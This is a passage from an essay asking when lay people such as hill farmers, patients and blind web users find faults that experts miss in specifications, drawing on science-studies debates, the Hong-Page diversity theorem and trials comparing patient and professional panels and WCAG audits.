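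*Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge* (Krick, 2025) offers a looser test that fits the anglers' case better. Knowledge is useful to a decision-maker if it bears on the problem and is not something everybody, including the decision-maker, already has. Krick's example is the experience of young migrants in a deprived neighbourhood, which city planners want but struggle to get. By that standard, a relevant fact that is common knowledge among anglers can still be useful to decision-makers who don't know it.

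Collins and Evans also explain why a correct objection may have no effect. Two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. The farmers did not have to learn radiochemistry, provided that the ministry's scientists were willing to learn enough about farming to understand them. When neither side can do this, Collins and Evans recommend an intermediary who can speak to both. A study that looks only at the final document would not credit the lay group for a correct objection that nobody understood.

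### Who decides what the question is

Two well-known replies appeared in the same journal the following year. Wynne (2003) objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* that Collins and Evans treat public disputes as disagreements over factual claims, and so ask only who is competent to judge those claims. Jasanoff (2003) objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* that institutions help decide who counts as an expert and which parts of a problem count as technical, so an analyst can't sort people by expertise before looking at the politics.

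Wynne restated his side in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). When officials describe a dispute over a new technology as a "risk issue", they assume that risk is all anybody cares about, which implies that people who reject the official risk estimate must have misunderstood it. But those people may accept the estimate and object to something else, such as who will control the technology or whether its owners have told the truth in the past. Wynne says his subject was who gets to choose what is worth knowing, but his critics keep asking how much the public knows.

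Requirements engineering uses K for beliefs about the world and R for the statement of what people need. Collins and Evans have a theory about who can check K, while Wynne and Jasanoff ask who writes R. The patient with arthritis who could not open the childproof bottle was correcting R.

Collins and Evans divide a decision into a technical phase, where people earn a say through what they know, and a political phase, where everyone with a stake has a right to a say. Choosing the requirement would belong to the political phase. Wynne answers that the two phases are hard to separate cleanly in practice, because technical work usually already includes a choice of which question to answer. The British limit on caesium supports him. It looked purely scientific, but the choice to set it per kilogram of meat also settled how much hill farmers would lose for a given gain in safety.

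The objection is strong against anyone who would make expertise the only criterion for taking part. It explains less well why lay people are right about facts, and, as in the dispute over accessibility standards, no measurement can settle what a requirement ought to include. An organiser can vary who sets the question. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff lists framing among the points that governments should examine when they assess a technology, along with who is vulnerable, how costs and benefits are distributed, and how institutions learn. Lay members who are given a closed checklist have no part in the framing.

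### What one patient's experience can't show

In *Belief, Knowledge and Expertise* (2003), the medical sociologist Lindsay Prior criticized the idea of the lay expert. He accepted that patients know a great deal about their own lives and circumstances, but wrote that "lay people can be wrong". He argued that experience rarely equips a person to understand what causes a disease or how to manage it, because it is knowledge of a single case.

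Suppose 100 people take a new tablet and 12 of them get severe headaches within a month, but ten of those 12 would have had headaches anyway. Each of the 12 has good reason to suspect the tablet, but the chance that it caused her headache is two in 12, or about 17%. She can't tell whether she is one of the two, however closely she attends to her own body. But she knows better than anyone how bad the headache is and that she can't drive to work with it, and a trial that records only blood pressure will miss both.

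Research on what patients tell one another fits this division. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* compared advice from patients with advice from clinicians. It found that clinicians mostly gave medical information as instructions, while patients wrote more about personal matters and used stories to pass on ways of coping. People who talk about different things will probably notice different faults, although comparing their advice does not test whether it is right.

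Steven Epstein, whose study of AIDS activists helped to popularise the term "lay expertise", returned to it in a 2023 handbook chapter. According to a review of the handbook, *What expertise, for what, and whose democratic politics?*, he holds that lay expertise is more than lived experience. People build it collectively by combining their own ways of understanding with ideas from professionals, who have themselves drawn a good deal of their knowledge from lay people. This is the best available answer to Prior. His criticism applies to a patient on her own, but the activists worked together, comparing cases, reading the journals and arguing with virologists.

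The answer has limits. If all 100 patients in the tablet example compare notes, they learn that 12 of them had headaches, but they need a comparison group to learn that ten would have had them anyway. Pooling gives the group more than a single case to go on, but to learn about causes it has to borrow or invent other methods. Epstein's answer also weakens the AIDS case as evidence for experience alone, because the leading activists had taught themselves so much of the science.

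*EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development* recounts a dilemma in patient and public involvement (PPI) known as the "PPI paradox". Ives and colleagues argued that patients need training to contribute to research, but that training may weaken the outlook researchers invited them for. Staley replied that lay views complement those of technical experts, because lay people know what research would help them and how to make taking part bearable.

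### Seeing from a social position

Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed standpoint theory from the 1970s onwards. It makes the modest claim that a person's place in society makes some facts easier to see. In the 1980s, for example, Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black domestic workers in white American households, who saw things about those families that outsiders never did. These workers have to understand their employers to keep their jobs, while their employers can get by without understanding them.

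In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie argues that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about how their position shapes what they see. She rejects the ideas that members of a group share some essence and that they automatically know better. The more careful defenders of standpoint theory do not hold the bolder claim, for which critics often attack it, that belonging to a disadvantaged group gives a person knowledge or makes her word more reliable in general.

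The two claims lead to different choices about whom to involve. Suppose a city wants to test its rules for wheelchair ramps on buses. Under the bolder claim, any wheelchair user will do. Under the modest one, a bus driver who lowers a ramp twenty times a day and knows when it jams could be a better choice than a wheelchair user who always travels by car and may know nothing about the ramps. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* similarly advises medical researchers to involve whoever has the most relevant knowledge from experience, who may be a patient, a carer, a member of the public or a health professional.

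A further idea about power gives substance to the modest claim, which can otherwise sound too obvious to be a theory. Wynne suggests that the more power people have, the less they question their own assumptions, and he is careful to attribute this to their situation rather than to the sort of people they are. An official can leave a bad forecast in place for weeks with little consequence for himself, while a farmer who can't sell his lambs has to ask what went wrong. The same pressure can also mislead, because a person who is losing money has a motive to find a culprit, and some of the farmers settled on Sellafield as the only one.

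Position also affects what people are willing to say. Wynne describes a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. Blaming the plant would have set him against neighbours who depended on it, but farmers he dealt with from further away were sure it was at fault. Others suspected the plant but kept quiet around local people. An organiser who asked such people to report problems at a public meeting would have heard about fewer than they had noticed.

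An affected person also lacks a scientist's distance from the subject. Krick writes that insight and interest are hard to separate in such testimony. She proposes balancing the group by including people with different interests, so that their biases partly cancel out. This works only if their interests do differ, and twenty hill farmers have much the same reason to want the restrictions lifted.

### The Hong and Page theorem

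The last, more general explanation is that outsiders help because they are different. Its best-known support is a mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page, published in 2004 as *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

They began with a simulation that placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random value up to 100. Each problem solver had a list of three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, each member started where the last got stuck. A group of ten solvers picked at random beat a group of the ten best individuals by about two points on average. The best individuals tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

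The theorem generalises this, and it needs several conditions:

- There is a finite set of possible solutions with a single best one, and every solver can see which of two solutions is better.
- No solver ever makes things worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the group is stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on it.
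- One kind of solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will almost surely do better than an equally large group of the top individual performers from a very large population. The proof is that a large random group contains every kind of solver, so someone can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one. In a very large population, the top performers are all copies of the single best kind, so they all stop at the same place.

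The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the "diversity trumps ability" theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an easily repaired gap in the stated assumptions, but her main complaint was that the theorem is trivial. The assumptions guarantee that someone can always help, and the "best" team consists of clones, so the conclusion is hardly a discovery about people. She also argued that the simulation shows only that randomness can improve a search procedure, which computer scientists already knew.

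Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem's usefulness in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017). In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer answered the point about the simulation, arguing that the random groups succeeded because they were varied, not because they were chosen at random. Singer seems to be right about the simulation. But the same year he, Patrick Grim and colleagues reported in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on the landscape, the pattern of values the groups search. Hong and Page had used random values, so skill on one ring was little help on the next. When neighbouring points had similar values, as they do in many real problems, skill carried over and groups of the best performers could win.

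The first condition is the least realistic for specification review. In the model, everybody recognises an improvement as soon as someone proposes it, so there are no false alarms and nobody has to investigate anything. The farmers did not get such immediate recognition. The fourth condition is also a problem because it assumes that someone in the room can see the remaining fault, which is what an organiser most needs to find out.

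### Independent errors

A simpler point survives all this, and it needs no theorem about diversity. A second reviewer helps by catching what the first one misses, so the overlap between their misses matters as much as the second reviewer's skill. If the first misses a share m₁ of the faults and the second a share m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero when one person's misses don't help predict the other's, positive when they tend to miss the same faults, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. The invented figures below compare three possible partners for an expert who misses 30 of every 100 faults.

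| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the expert | Both miss | New faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 30% | 0.6 | 22% | 8 |
| Patient without research training | 60% | 0 | 18% | 12 |
| The same patient after training | 40% | 0.5 | 23% | 7 |

Of the three reviewers, the untrained patient performs worst alone but adds the most to the expert's review. Training improves her own reviewing but makes her less useful to this expert, which illustrates the PPI paradox. If training left her misses uncorrelated with the expert's, the order would reverse, because she would then catch 18 faults that the expert missed.

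Trained people share blind spots even when they work apart. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program from the same specification, working separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This doesn't show that patients or farmers would have failed on different inputs. They may have grown up with the same false beliefs as the experts, so their independence has to be measured too.

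### What each explanation predicts

These explanations overlap, but they disagree about enough to be tested:

- **Practice.** If Collins and Evans are right, people with long practice in the relevant activity should find more real faults than either scientists from unrelated fields or members of the public without that practice.
- **Translation.** Also on their account, more of a lay group's correct findings should reach the final document when someone who understands both sides presents them.
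- **Framing.** If Wynne and Jasanoff are right, lay reviewers who are free to challenge the question should report missing outcomes and needs that the same people would not report on a closed checklist.
- **Single cases.** If Prior is right, patients' reports should hold up well on burdens and daily routines, and produce many more false alarms on causes and rates.
- **Pooling.** If Epstein is right, an organised group that compares cases and borrows professional methods should do better than the same number of patients questioned separately, and the gap should be widest on causes.
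- **Exposure.** On the modest version of standpoint theory, how often a person has met the situation should predict what she finds better than which group she belongs to. On the bolder version, membership should still help after allowing for exposure.
- **Independence.** If difference is all that matters, an expert from another discipline whose skill and overlap with the first panel match the lay group's should add just as many new faults.

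## Experiments that add patients to expert groups

Testing predictions like these requires changing who reviews a specification while keeping everything else the same. Medical researchers have come closest, since they routinely randomise people and many guideline bodies and research funders already expect patients to take part. A few of their experiments compare the questions, outcomes or priorities that groups choose with and without patients, which is directly relevant to the quality of a specification. Many more count how many people join a trial, or ask whether people understood or liked the information they received. Those results are only indirectly relevant, because a well-written leaflet can describe a trial that measures the wrong thing.

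### Two panels on brain scans

An amyloid PET scan shows whether a living person's brain contains plaques of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The scan cannot diagnose dementia by itself. In 2016 the American Academy of Neurology was starting work on a guideline about when to use it. Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues used that occasion to run an experiment close to the equal-numbers comparison, and reported it in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (2018).

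A guideline panel begins by writing the questions that the guideline will answer. Each question includes a group of patients, a test or treatment, an alternative to compare it with, an outcome and a time period. Reviewers then search for studies that fit, so the list of questions is their specification. If an outcome is missing from the list, reviewers can search without error and still find nothing on it.

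Two panels of eight people wrote questions for the same guideline on the same day. One included four lay members: a man with mild cognitive impairment, his spouse, the spouse of a person with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The other instead had four extra members of the academy's guideline committee, none of them a specialist in the subject. The physicians picked sealed envelopes to determine their panel, with a separate set for each role to keep specialist knowledge balanced. Everyone read the same three-page briefing and attended the same training before the panels went to separate rooms.

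The two lists of questions were largely similar. Both panels asked about people at risk who had no symptoms, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia. Both wanted to know how accurately the scan identified Alzheimer's, and they compared it with much the same alternatives. The main differences were these:

| Only the panel with patients asked about | Only the physicians' panel asked about |
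|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years after the scan | The consequences of having the scan, such as costs and quality of life |
| How fast a person with Alzheimer's dementia will decline | How common positive scans are among people without Alzheimer's dementia |
| Which type of dementia a person has | The accuracy of the scan combined with a standard evaluation |

The time points seem to address something the physicians' panel missed. For people who did not yet have dementia, that panel asked whether the scan could predict a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's. A scan could do that well and still leave someone unable to decide whether to move house this year. The patient told his panel that he wanted to know whether he had "six months to live or six years", and the lay members repeatedly raised the need to plan. But the physicians on his panel also helped choose the time points.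 The question about types of dementia may have come more from them than from the patient, who said that the type mattered less for his own prognosis than whether he would lose his mental abilities.

The right-hand column doesn't fit the expectation that patients are the ones who raise quality of life. The panel with patients discussed the consequences of the scan but decided not to include a question about them. This may have had little effect on the guideline, because each panel also listed the scan's benefits and harms separately, and those lists largely overlapped.

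With only one panel of each kind, the differences could also be due to chance. Suppose any panel, with or without patients, has an even chance of writing down each of twelve optional items. Two panels will then differ on six items on average, each listing three that the other omits, as in the table. The transcripts are some evidence that the patients were responsible for the time points and the rate of decline, but the number of differences is not. If panels with patients had a 50% chance of asking about time points and panels of physicians had a 20% chance, researchers would need nearly 40 panels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

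The panel with patients also met for longer, 4 hours 11 minutes compared with 2 hours 55 minutes, partly because the physicians on the other panel forgot to write plain-language versions of their questions. The four lay members spoke 14% of the words in their meeting, the same share as the non-specialist committee members who replaced them on the other panel. The committee members asked how the scan works, while the patients and carers talked about what it is like to go years without a diagnosis. The investigators knew which panel each transcript came from when they analysed it. The participants knew what the study was about, so the physicians may have listened to the patients more carefully than usual.

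### Checking the patients' questions

A later measurement can show whether other patients want to know about rates of decline, but not whether a guideline ought to ask about them, because that is a disagreement about the requirement. Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019), in *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, followed the same guideline through a survey, a month of public comment and a final joint meeting of the two panels in July 2017.

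The survey respondents were 107 patients, carers and advocates and 114 clinicians. The lay respondents thought it extremely important to cover people with no symptoms, but the physicians gave this group low priority. Patients and carers worried more about false negatives (missed cases), while clinicians worried more about false positives. The patient on the panel agreed with the lay respondents, saying he would much rather start a treatment and find out he had not needed it than miss one that could have slowed the disease.

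Such a difference can put a threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a doctor must decide how probable a disease has to be before she acts on it. Call the harm of acting on a false positive F, the harm of missing a real case M, and the probability of disease p. Acting risks an expected harm of (1 − p)F and waiting risks pM, so she should act when

p > F / (F + M)

A clinician who thinks a false positive and a missed case are equally bad would set the threshold at 50%. A patient who thinks a missed case is four times as bad would set it at 20%, even if they agree on every fact about the test. A panel of only clinicians could therefore get the facts right and still choose a threshold that patients would reject. The guideline had not reached the stage of choosing a threshold, so the study shows only that the two groups weigh the errors differently.

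Public comment mostly attracted professionals. Of the 54 respondents, 37 identified themselves as neurologists or other specialists, and Armstrong and colleagues could confirm only that at least two of the others were patients or members of the public. Several commenters wanted to drop people without symptoms from the guideline, and some objected to using the scan for prognosis. The final panel kept both topics. One of its methodologists pointed to the survey and asked, "how can we not ask it?" A moderator added that asking the question did not mean recommending the scan, and that the guideline would very likely advise against scanning people without symptoms.

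Some of the objections were factual. Amyloid reaches a plateau early in Alzheimer's disease, so the amount in the brain may reveal little about how fast a person will decline. If so, the patients asked a good question that the scan can't help answer. The survey supports the claim that patients need this information, but only the evidence review can establish whether the scan provides it. The investigators also built the survey from items that one panel or the other had already proposed, so it could confirm an outcome that the four lay members had thought of but was a poor way to discover one they had missed.

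The lay members spoke 7.7% of the words at the final meeting, and not all of their points fitted the guideline. The patient objected that doctors lump memory and understanding together as "cognitive", which did not describe his problem. A carer said that her husband's way of life had kept him functioning into the 23rd year of his illness. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a reader could see both remarks as an unnecessary use of time. The patient's remark might have exposed a fault in how researchers define cognitive impairment, but nobody looked into it. The carer inferred a cause from a single case, as Prior warned patients tend to do.

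### Priorities in six Quebec communities

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, compared several groups of each kind. The health authority of Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 people, had told its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care from a menu of 37 quality indicators. Their choices would go into their contracts with the authority.

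Patients at all six sites, 83 in total, first spent a day discussing their care and voted for five indicators each. The researchers then randomly chose three sites where the professionals would see the patients' votes and spend two days agreeing on priorities with five or six of the patients. At the other three, the professionals deliberated among themselves for two days without seeing the votes. In total, 89 professionals took part.

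The main outcome was the correlation between patients' and professionals' rankings of the indicators, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It rose from 0.27 to 0.69 at the sites with patients and from 0.18 to 0.19 at the others. Boivin and colleagues describe the difference between these changes, 0.41, as a 41% increase in agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 58%. With six sites, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get patients, so even if agreement rose more at every site with patients than at any site without them, random assignment alone would produce that result 1 time in 20. The reported p-value, below 0.01, therefore depends partly on a statistical model of the individual votes.

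Agreement is an ambiguous measure of quality because it would also rise if the patients simply gave in, but here both groups changed their priorities. Professionals came to favour timely appointments with a primary care provider and lost interest in collaboration between healthcare organisations. Patients adopted the professionals' interest in helping people manage their own illness and gave less weight to respect and empathy, which had mattered to them at the start. Someone who thinks respect belongs on the list could reasonably say that deliberation made that part of the list worse.

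The content of the lists is more informative. Timely appointments were the patients' second-highest priority in the initial vote, but no professional at the three sites without patients chose them. Extra professionals might have changed this, but three separate groups all passed over the same item, so the omission is less likely to be a fluke of one committee than in the brain-scan study.

The professionals had timely appointments on their list but ranked them below other items. The patients therefore corrected the weight given to a known outcome, and they had little chance to do more. Before the trial began, the researchers had reduced 1,489 published indicators to a short list, and added two when a test group of nine patients and 11 professionals suggested improvements. The list was then fixed, so the trial cannot test the prediction that lay people will report missing outcomes if they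 are free to challenge the question.

Involving patients raised the cost of setting priorities by 17%, and the groups took 10% longer to agree. Professionals were equally willing to use the chosen indicators at sites with and without patient involvement, which suggests that patients had not pushed them into choices they thought unworkable. The trial did not measure whether anyone got an appointment sooner.

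### When patients see the professionals' scores

The patients in Quebec changed their minds after two days of conversation, but seeing other people's ratings may sometimes be enough. In a Delphi survey, people rate a list of items, see how others rated them, and then rate the items again. Researchers often use these surveys to develop a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of what every trial in a disease should measure. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when patients and professionals see each other's ratings.

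The researchers used three surveys. In two, participants chose outcomes for trials of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. In the third, they chose what surgeons should tell patients before an operation for oesophageal cancer. About 420 patients and 250 professionals completed both rounds, scoring each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either only their own group's scores or both groups' scores. An item stayed on a group's list if at least 70% of the group scored it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or lower.

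| Survey | Patients and professionals agreed, own group's scores shown | Patients and professionals agreed, both groups' scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% of items | 74% of items |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% of items | 94% of items |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% of items | 78% of items |

Agreement rose in all three surveys, and the kind of feedback changed whether an item stayed on a group's list in 3% to 22% of cases. One such item was passing blood after colorectal surgery. In the first round, patients gave it an average of 7 and professionals an average of 5. In the second, 79% of the patients who saw only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores. Under the 70% rule, 55% is too low to keep the item on the patients' list.

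Brookes and colleagues suggest that the patients may have adjusted their scores to match the professionals', but this does not explain every change. For example, patients who learned that professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than they did became less likely to call it essential. Some of the changes may be due to chance. In the colorectal survey, feedback made a statistically detectable difference to patients' scores on four of 46 items, and chance alone would produce two or three.

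Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone both sets of scores because it brings the groups closer together. They also point out that there is no correct core set to check the result against. Their advice makes sense if the goal is a list that patients and surgeons will both accept. But it can hide what surgeons have missed, because patients may withdraw a sound objection when they see that surgeons do not share it. Sharing scores also breaks the assumption behind capture-recapture that one group's findings do not affect the other's. An organiser can avoid both problems by recording each group's first list before sharing it.

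Stronger feedback does not always have more influence. In another randomised comparison, *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* (2026), some participants saw a summary of the five top-rated items in addition to the usual scores. The summary made little difference to how many people prioritised those items in the next round.

### Consent forms and leaflets

Researchers have also run randomised tests of documents that patients helped to write. These are easier to run than comparisons of panels, because one rewritten form can go to hundreds of people. *Consumer involvement in consent document development* (Guarino, Elbourne and colleagues, 2006) reports a large test within a treatment trial of 1,092 Gulf War veterans with chronic illnesses. The researchers randomly assigned the trial's 20 medical centres to use either a consent form written by the investigators or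 a version revised by a group of veterans.

The veterans' version made no detectable difference to understanding, satisfaction, refusals or adherence to the trial. On a 0-to-1 scale of understanding, people given that version scored 0.020 higher when they joined and 0.021 lower three months later, with confidence intervals extending to only about 0.055 in either direction. This is good evidence that the revision did not matter, but weaker evidence about what veterans can contribute, because the group had not suggested dramatic changes and so the two forms were much alike. Guarino and colleagues add that the group may not have been representative of the people in the trial.

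In *Can a Public and Patient Involvement (PPI) Informed Participant Information Leaflet (PIL)*, O'Neill, Knapp and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough revision in Dublin. Sixteen people who had survived cancers such as oesophageal and stomach cancer worked on the leaflet for a trial of an exercise programme. They asked for colour, numbered sections and a simpler title, with the key facts on the first page and more emphasis on the benefits of taking part. The researchers then randomly sent either the original or the revised leaflet to 307 potential participants, who did not know there were two versions.

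Of those who received the patients' version, 30.7% joined the trial, compared with 26.6% of those who received the standard one, a difference of about six people. Both groups scored 29.1 out of 36 for the quality of their decision-making. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on enrolment. If the observed rates were the true ones, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The choice of advisers may also have mattered. Twelve of the 16 had completed the same exercise programme in an earlier study. They knew a lot about the illness and the programme, but they had all agreed to take part in it, so they may not have known why other people refuse.

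### What enrolment can and can't measure

Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, combined the results of studies like these. In the seven randomised studies of enrolment, patient and public involvement increased the odds of joining a trial by a factor of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 of every 1,000 people approached would normally join, about 14 more would join with involvement. The later Dublin result corresponds to a factor of 1.22, which is consistent with this estimate, although it was not statistically significant alone. There was too little evidence to tell whether involvement affects how many participants stay in a trial.

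Crocker and colleagues also compared projects in which at least one adviser had lived with the condition, as a patient or carer, with projects in which none had. Involvement multiplied the odds of enrolment by 3.14 when an adviser had this experience and by 1.07 when none did. The difference is consistent with the idea that lived experience brings expertise, but the comparison was exploratory and included 12 studies without randomisation. Crocker and colleagues judged 11 of those to be at serious risk of bias and the twelfth at critical risk. They also recorded advisers as having no experience of the condition whenever a paper did not mention any and its authors did not reply. The two groups of projects may have differed in many other ways.

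Two of the non-randomised studies recruited people to diabetes trials through churches, and their opposite results show how much can depend on the setting. In one, Catholic partners in a Mexican-American community suggested and helped to run a series of talks on healthy living, and the odds of enrolment were more than 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In the other, churches recruited African-Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolment were less than half those for recruitment through the health system. The investigators suspected that people did not want their congregations to know about their illness. If so, a few members of the congregation could have warned the investigators beforehand, although neither study was strong enough to establish the cause.

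We can learn little about specification failures from these results. In nearly all the randomised studies, professionals such as graphic designers or video producers had also worked on the materials, and only Guarino's experiment tested a contribution from patients alone. A leaflet can also attract more people by overselling the trial. Enrolment would be a better guide if patients had changed the trial itself, since people may refuse a study that demands too many hospital visits or offers nothing they value. But Crocker and colleagues found no study that measured enrolment after patients helped to design a trial or choose its question.

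*Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022), a wider review, collected 23 randomised trials, all with a moderate or high risk of bias. It found some evidence that patients and the public identify a broader range of priorities, which complement those of professionals. Four large trials in the review measured a direct outcome, which is rare, and found that involving members of the public in services for pregnant women reduced deaths among newborn babies, though not among mothers. But members of the public had helped to deliver the services as well as to develop them, so the deaths may have fallen because the plans were better, because more people were carrying them out, or both.

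## Side-by-side comparisons of what users and expert standards detect

Faults in websites are easier to confirm than omissions from a guideline. If a blind visitor can't find out which room an exhibit is in, a researcher can watch the attempt fail and then check whether the accessibility standard has a rule against the cause. Researchers have compared users with experts for web pages, and patients with clinicians for the side effects of cancer drugs. Because both groups report on the same thing, researchers can measure how much their findings overlap.

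### Blind users and WCAG 2.0

Power and colleagues recruited 32 blind people who used screen readers, which turn the contents of a page into speech or Braille. Twenty-nine had been online for at least seven years, and 18 rated themselves advanced or expert with their screen reader. The researchers chose 16 websites, including those of Ticketmaster, the British Museum and several public bodies, and set two or three ordinary tasks on each, such as booking concert tickets. Ten people tried each site while thinking aloud. In total, the participants ran into 1,383 problems.

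That figure counts encounters, so if six people have trouble with the same unlabelled button, it adds six problems to the total. Common faults therefore count for more than rare ones, which is reasonable for judging harm, but the number of separate faults must be smaller.

Three researchers independently coded a subset of the recordings and agreed on a list of problem categories. For each problem, the team then looked for a relevant WCAG success criterion (a testable rule). A problem counted as covered only if a criterion clearly addressed what had gone wrong. The team classed criteria that fitted only from a certain point of view as marginal and did not count them. Counting these would have raised the reported coverage. The researchers then checked whether the page passed the relevant criterion.

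| Status of the problem under WCAG 2.0 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No directly relevant criterion | 49.6% | 686 |
| Relevant criterion, which the page broke | 42.0% | 581 |
| Relevant criterion, which the page met | 8.4% | 116 |

WCAG 2.0 covered the problems in the second and third rows, which made up 50.4% of the total. But a flawless audit would have flagged only those in the second row, because the pages in the third row had done what the standard required.

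Six categories, accounting for 256 problems, had no relevant WCAG criterion. In 187 of these problems, people either failed to find content where they expected it or found it somewhere unexpected. For example, visitors to a museum site followed a link to an object and found nothing about which room it was in. The other four categories were slow pages, documents with no alternative format, overcomplicated site structures and broken links. WCAG only partly covered some other categories. One criterion covers skipping blocks that recur on every page, such as menus, but none covers skipping a long sales pitch on a single page. Screen-reader users may have to listen to much of a pitch that sighted visitors can glance past.

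The 116 problems on compliant pages are the clearest specification failures. Unclear links caused 41 of them. Another 16 concerned videos, for which the standard's lowest level accepts a written description in place of a spoken one. The sites had supplied the text, but the users wanted audio, so this minimum was too low for the people the standard was meant to serve.

The site with the fully compliant home page had 51 problems, about five per visitor, and the visitors rated 18 of them major or catastrophic. Only one site had fewer. Ticketmaster, whose home page broke 35 criteria, had 198.

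Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not, and they argue that basic conformance doesn't mean fewer problems. But in their site-by-site totals, the seven sites that conformed at some level, counting three that had failed one criterion once, averaged 59 problems, and the other nine averaged 108. Other differences between the sites could contribute to this gap, since selling tickets online is more complicated than publishing a few pages of information. Still, these totals give little support to the idea that the rules make no difference.

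The team also looked only for rules that matched users' problems, so it did not count the breaches that no user noticed. Without a complete list from both the users and the rules, nobody can use capture-recapture to estimate how many problems are missing from both.

### Other disabilities

An earlier British investigation covered more sites and more kinds of disability. For the Disability Rights Commission's *The Web* (2004), researchers at City University in London asked 50 people to carry out tasks on 100 websites. The panel included people who were blind, partially sighted, deaf or hard of hearing, dyslexic or physically impaired. Blind people completed 53% of their tasks, compared with an average of 82% for the other groups.

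The investigation identified 585 problems, of which 45% did not violate any rule in WCAG 1.0, the version then in force. When Power and colleagues coded their own data against that version, it did not cover 57% of the problems. The wider range of disabilities in the investigation may explain some of the difference, and so may the way the problems were coded. Experts working with the panel identified some of the 585 problems, so the list does not come only from lay users.

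The faults that users detect depend heavily on which affected people take part. Freire (2012), in *Disabled people and the Web*, extended the research on 16 websites to 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people. Poor navigation troubled everyone. But partially sighted people struggled with colour contrast and small text, while dyslexic people struggled with difficult language and the lack of search features and spelling aids. Even a large panel of blind users would probably report few of these faults.

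Neither design leaves much room for false alarms from users, because both define a problem as real if someone gets stuck. But users can't always tell whether the page, the browser or the screen reader caused the problem, and the Disability Rights Commission attributed some of the uncovered problems to shortcomings in assistive technology.

Automated checkers, by contrast, produced many false alarms. When experts inspected 20 of the Commission's sites, 95% of the warnings they checked were not violations. But if the experts had not checked the warnings by hand, they would have missed 69% of the problems that the rules did cover.

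### How reliably experts apply the rules

The problems a standard detects depend on who applies it. *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2010) reports a study in which 22 experts and 27 non-experts judged four complicated pages, including ones from Facebook and Bloomberg, against all 61 WCAG 2.0 criteria. The standard's publisher considers a criterion testable if at least 80% of knowledgeable inspectors agree on whether a page meets it. About half the criteria fell short of that threshold. The experts missed 32% of true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. These are the error rates that Power and colleagues cite. The non-experts did worse on both counts.

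Those non-experts were university students with 14 hours of accessibility training, not people who depend on a screen reader. The study also counted a problem as "true" only if it breached a criterion, so an expert could have scored perfectly and still missed every problem outside the standard.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of what a single audit would find. If an expert missed 32% of the 581 breaches that troubled Power's blind users, she would catch about 395 of them, or 29% of all 1,383 problems. This assumes that the breaches users run into are as hard to spot as other breaches, which may not be true.

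A second expert would help less than if the two experts' mistakes were independent. If each expert independently missed 32% of the true problems, both would miss only about 10%. *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property*, a later study by the same team, found that two experienced evaluators together caught at most 76% of true problems, so both missed at least 24%. These figures come from different studies, so they can only be combined roughly, but they imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the experts' misses. This suggests that accessibility experts, like Knight and Leveson's programmers, tend to fail in the same places.

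### Accessibility or ordinary usability

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2004), which publishes the standard, immediately disputed the 45% figure, saying its guidelines already addressed 95% of the barriers in the British report. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. W3C's percentage covers only the most frequent problems, about 425 of the 585. It also includes 18% that belong to a separate standard for browsers and media players, leaving 77% for WCAG. W3C seems to have asked whether a rule addressed each type of problem, while the investigators asked whether the site had broken a rule.

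W3C was right that some faults lie outside a web developer's control. If a screen reader can't detect a correctly coded link, rewriting the page may not help. The user can't use the link whether the fault is in the page or the screen reader, but in this case the screen reader's specification needs correcting.

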